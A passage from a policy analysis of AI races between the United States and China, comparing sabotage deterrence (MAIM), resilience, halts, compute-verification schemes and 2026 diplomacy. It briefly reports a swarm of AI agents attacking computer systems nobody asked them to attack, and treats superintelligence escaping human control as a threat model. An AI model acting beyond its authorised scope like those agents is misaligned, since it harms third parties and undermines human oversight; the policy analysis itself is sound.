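
MAIM can work without the victim retaliating, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, but any retaliation must be limited. If China expected the United States to answer an attack on a data centre by bombing Chinese cities, it would probably not attack, so its threat would not be credible. If it attacked anyway, nuclear war could follow.

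Hendrycks and Khoja think that a bid for total dominance could be considered an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence. The American government would be unlikely to agree while its own facilities were under physical attack. IAPS notes that the government could threaten severe retaliation in advance to deter China from attacking.

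The limited evidence from recent wars is not encouraging, because Ukraine attacked Russian data centres in retaliation. But the two countries were already at war, and no nuclear power has openly attacked another's data centres in peacetime.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 10. If the only penalty for being caught is losing the project, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%. If the rival would also do 100 units of damage to the rest of the country, that threshold falls to 45%. A threat to punish the whole country therefore deters much better than a threat to stop its project, but it is also much more likely to start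 a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a state from racing. The state might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking its rival, or divert money from AI to defences. If it ignored several warnings, other governments would at least know what it intended.

Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each country watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees. Russia adds to this danger. Its AI industry is weak, so it cannot expect to catch up, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it might prefer a preventive war if it could neither steal nor disrupt the leading models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that threat.

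### Why a secure project undermines MAIM

A project built to SL5, the standard meant to stop the most capable states, would try to keep Chinese intelligence out completely, but MAIM requires China to be able to see the project and stop it. IAPS therefore advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue SL5. By contrast, it advises those who prefer a race to strengthen data centres, learn to train models across several sites, and promise severe retaliation.

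| | Rival can see the project's progress | Rival cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival can disable the site | It can wait until the danger is real, but may steal what it sees | It may attack on suspicion |
| Rival cannot disable the site | It may threaten other targets if it is losing | It has to guess, and will probably race |

MAIM's supporters want both countries to be in the top left of the table. A project with excellent security against spies and saboteurs would be in the bottom right. The most dangerous position may be the top right, where a rival can destroy the site but knows little about what is happening inside. A project would end up there if it isolated its network but left its power supply exposed, so it should not put off defending against sabotage.

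Deliberately leaving SL5 unfinished would be a mistake. A flaw that let Chinese intelligence watch the project could also let it copy the weights, and criminals or other states could use the same flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which would be difficult if the leading models were easy to steal.

A government could instead protect the weights and methods fully while leaving the site's power supply vulnerable. China could then stop the project but not steal from it, and inspectors could show China how much computing power the project was using. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

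This arrangement suits only a government that would leave the weights locked up after an attack rather than move them to a weaker site to stay in the race. A government that wants a decisive advantage cannot offer its rival this reassurance, because it wants a system the rival cannot stop.

Strengthening a site also gives the rival a reason to attack before the work is finished. China might, for example, think that an attack has an 80% chance of success now but only 20% once the defences are complete. The United States can reduce this incentive by building the defences early, when the site has no advanced model for China to fear. If it waits until superintelligence seems close, the same defences will look like preparations for the final stage of a race.

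### Preparing to ride out the race

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies on resilience and defences instead of racing or threatening to attack. Its goals are to prevent a strategic disaster and leave later governments as many options as possible.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, but in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that it gets that history backwards. Each superpower kept enough weapons safe from attack to retaliate, so neither could win by striking first. Similarly, a rival would gain less from attacking an AI industry that could survive the attack.

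Mazarr's own version has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would improve its intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-related dangers. Preparations would include hiding, dispersing and defending data centres, and ensuring that essential services could work during a disruption. A RAND paper from July 2026 adds that managing AI risks well could itself become a strategic advantage if damaging incidents become common.

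(Mueller and Mazarr also helped write RAND's criticism of MAIM, so these proposals should not count as independent support for it.)

A promise not to attack would be hard to verify, and few governments would rely on it in a crisis. Dispersing the industry, as Mazarr recommends, would also give thieves more sites to target. A single national project is nearly the opposite of dispersal, although a reserve site, spare transformers and separate backups would give it some of the same resilience.

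The main disagreement is about how quickly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow gains in others. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country could get far ahead soon after it automated its research.

| Strategy | If AI's effects build up gradually | If one country suddenly leaps ahead |
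|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the rival | Risks war for a small gain in time | Could gain time when it matters most |
| MAIM | Offers no obvious moment to attack | Gives a strong reason to attack, but little time |
| Rideout | Leaves time to build defences | Could leave a country with defences that no longer work |

AI research has already sped up, but this does not show that anyone could turn a lead of a few months into military dominance. While that remains uncertain, rideout is the safer starting point, because spare equipment and better defences are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. A government that has made these preparations can still threaten or sabotage its rival later, whereas a government whose sabotage campaign had been discovered would find it much harder to return to restraint.

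## Limiting the race by agreement

If two rival states agreed not to build superintelligence and both kept their word, the agreement would protect them better than any physical security, because there would be no system to steal, subvert or take command of. But a state that stops while its rival secretly continues could lose the race, so each side has to be able to check that the other has stopped.

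### What each kind of agreement would protect

Rivals could halt the most advanced development, set a ceiling that no model may exceed, promise not to attack each other's projects, or build the system together.

| Agreement | Theft | Subversion | A captured chain of command | A rival finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Leaves only existing models to steal | Leaves only existing models to alter | Leaves no superintelligence to command | Possible only through a secret project |
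| Ceiling | Limits what a thief can gain | Still a danger in any widely used model | Limits the harm a false order can do | Easier for a cheat who is already close to the ceiling |
| Mutual assurances | No protection | No protection | No protection | Sabotage becomes less likely, but the race continues |
| Joint project with the rival | The rival already has access | The rival's engineers help train the model | The rival shares command openly | Possible if a partner leaves or cheats |

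A halt gives the most protection, but laboratories would still have to guard their existing weights. A state that wanted to break the agreement could start from a stolen model, which would take fewer chips than training its own and give inspectors less time to notice.

A joint project gives the rival much of what it would otherwise have to steal, so it has less reason to attack. If every serious order needed both governments' approval, neither could use the system against the other. But the rival's engineers would learn the project's methods and could take them home if the partnership broke up.

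The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan for an international authority to control the most dangerous work. The Soviet Union, whose scientists were already working from Klaus Fuchs's reports, wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. The Americans wanted inspections first, and the talks failed.

### The case for a halt

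In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They expect governments to need it for a worldwide halt, which would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely.

The division makes the proposal easier to accept. A government that doubts superintelligence would escape human control may still want to be able to stop a terrorist group or a reckless company. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate the risks of a halt against those of three alternatives:

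| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deterring each other by threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements that reflect MIRI's view that superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control. A reader who thinks control is likely would change the first column but would still have to address the high rating for war. The halt's low rating for war depends on states complying. If one refused, the others might have to choose between letting it continue and attacking its data centres.

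*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes a long delay instead. In its scenario, states put off superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. There would then be no algorithmic secrets to steal. However, if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with many more competitors close to the front. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", deterrence that threatens computing power instead of cities, so it has some of the same dangers as MAIM.

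### What inspectors would have to find

A workable limit would probably start with computing power, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run at that limit would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days and draw about 60 megawatts.

That is enough electricity for about 50,000 American homes, but a large factory can use as much. At the other extreme, a commercial site with two million H100s could finish the run in a day and a half, and its electricity bill would barely change. Satellites can therefore detect the largest sites but not what the chips inside are doing.

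Better methods make both problems worse. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, after two years a cheat could match the banned run with about 3,600 chips and seven megawatts. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly or restrict research as well.

| Check | How it works | What it could miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Inspectors count chips at the factory and again at data centres | Smuggled chips, and those sold before the register began | Practical for new chips, but no international register exists |
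| Power and heat | Satellites and grid records reveal large sites | Small sites, and banned work at permitted ones | Usable now for the largest sites |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Ordinary training needs fast, constant exchanges of data, while serving customers does not | Training methods that exchange data rarely | Simple equipment, but unproven against a state |
| Repeating part of a run | Inspectors check that randomly chosen stretches give the declared result | Runs that nobody declared | Still a research problem |
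| Reports from the chips | Chips sign records of their location or work | Chips with a stolen key, or without the feature | Location checks look feasible, but secure records of work need more development |
| Spies and whistleblowers | People report what instruments can't detect | Small, loyal teams | In use, though governments may be unable to publish the evidence |

Slow links between groups of chips can keep them from training a large model together, but this check can weaken quickly. If two groups train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange two terabytes at every step, each exchange takes 4.4 hours over a one-gigabit connection, so 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. But some training methods exchange data only once every 500 steps or so, which cuts the total exchange time to 37 days. Inspectors would need to require much slower links, and even these would not stop a single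 group of chips large enough to train the model by itself.

Secret sites are the hardest to deal with. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 200,000 could complete the banned run in about two weeks.

However, the longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be exposed. If spies, satellites and whistleblowers together had a 5% chance each month of exposing a project, they would catch a three-year project 84% of the time but a six-month project only 26% of the time. Protecting existing model weights is therefore part of enforcing a treaty, because a state that cheats by stealing a model can finish sooner and is less likely to be caught.

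### Inspecting without spying

A thorough inspector of an AI laboratory would learn its methods and might steal its model weights. The inspected state would also worry that the inspector had planted something.

The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles reduced this problem. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile canister as it left the factory to check whether the missile was a permitted type without seeing its whole design.

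The equivalent for AI is to begin with the inspections that reveal least. Inspectors can count chips, seal cabinets, measure power and check cable capacity without seeing any code. They could also keep a hash of each day's training records, so the laboratory couldn't substitute false ones in a later dispute.

Some checks require access to the records themselves. Both states could build an isolated computer, agree on the program it runs, and let it report only whether the run complied. A daily yes or no carries one bit of information, far too little to leak a model's weights. The states would have to approve every question in advance, since a cleverly chosen one could still reveal a secret.

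Each side would also suspect the other of tampering with the computer. They could buy a batch of identical machines and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. This would probably catch widespread tampering, but neither side could be sure of finding a single altered chip. Such a system would need years of joint testing, so it could not support an agreement made in a hurry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a simpler arrangement. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and calls this the key to verifying any slowdown. This could work well between American companies. But China has little reason to believe an American evaluator's report on an American laboratory, and no American government would give a Chinese evaluator an employee's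 access.

### Whether a rival would keep its word

The security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed thought no agreement that relied on trusting China or Russia was possible, and pointed to past treaty violations. The history of arms control supports their view of agreements that do rely on trust. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

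Treaties that states could check did better. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited one. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke that treaty, but its inspections had ended in 2001.

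So the interviewees are right about promises, but their argument doesn't rule out an agreement with inspections. A better objection is that AI is harder to inspect than missiles because a model can be copied onto a drive. China also has less experience with such agreements, since it has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear forces.

China has its own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. An agreement on AI would need to survive changes of US government as well as Chinese cheating.

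### Mazarr's restraint without limits

Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium," avoids most of these problems because it doesn't limit AI development. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new AI abilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

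Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone. He would treat the promises as a base for further steps and rely mainly on resilience. He also accepts that either government might attack despite its promises if it came to believe that a sudden, decisive leap was possible.

The proposal would do little against theft, because a promise not to attack laboratories would leave both sides free to spy on them. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, and China would presumably do the same.

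An agreement to limit the race is also hard to reconcile with a national project that seeks a decisive advantage. A government can't convincingly promise not to subjugate its rival while it builds a system for that purpose. The promise would be more believable from a government that built secure laboratories but openly gave up any attempt at dominance.

### Paying to keep both options open

Another RAND paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, recommends that the United States not commit itself yet to racing or to restraint. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises this "Freedom of Action" strategy. The government would spend money now on things it would need later in either case:

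- AI safety research, and preparing society for disruption
- ways to monitor AI development and computing power at home and abroad, and to verify agreements
- security agencies that understand AI and can use it
- better information for decision-makers, and emergency plans

RAND sets out seven strategies the country might later choose. The country could seek dominance, develop superintelligence jointly with a group of countries including China, or prepare society to live with advanced AI. It could pursue a verified worldwide moratorium, or stop its own development and use force if necessary to stop everyone else's. It could also leave safety to markets and competition. If everything else failed, it could build protected settlements so some people survived.

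The right choice depends on five things that nobody yet knows:

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development is easier to justify |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building it becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can states cooperate to hold back? | Seek an agreement | Restraint would need coercion |
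| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Racing alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
| Can controls on technology stop a rival? | Enforced limits become possible | A rival can continue while others stop |

The strategy makes sense for verification, which takes years to develop. A government that waits to fund verification until it wants an agreement may not have it ready before the race is over. The funding is useful even if no agreement follows, since a register of chips also helps to measure a rival's progress.

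But keeping options open has drawbacks. China can't tell from secure sites and chip stockpiles whether the United States intends to race or only wants to be able to. Some options also expire, because a ceiling on AI is useless once a model has passed it. RAND's strategy therefore needs a date or warning sign that would force the government to decide.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells AI models, thinks current American policy is closest to leaving safety to markets. He compares it with improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts.

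### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2026, Amodei published a call for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

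The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry self-regulation and notes that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. This objection is a fair reason to want someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

President Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. China had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had earlier written that superintelligence could bring an "eternal 1991",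 a lasting Western advantage like the one that followed the Soviet collapse (AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*).

When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, writes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun.

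The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either may build. The governments also use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement, which calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese version, which calls them an AI dialogue. Talks can continue despite that difference, but a treaty would need one definition.

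At home, Trump chose voluntary rules. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It asks the companies to control and audit their AI in four layers, which include evaluation by outsiders and oversight by an independent board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If companies admit evaluators, inspectors could learn from the experience, but a company would not be fined for breaking a moral obligation.

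In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei proposed American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. China will probably find such coordination hard to reconcile with export limits meant to keep it behind.

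Britain wants a wider agreement. In a speech on 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office), its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but its declarations are not legally binding. The independent checks would matter most to a national project, if governments allowed them in their own secret laboratories as well as in companies.
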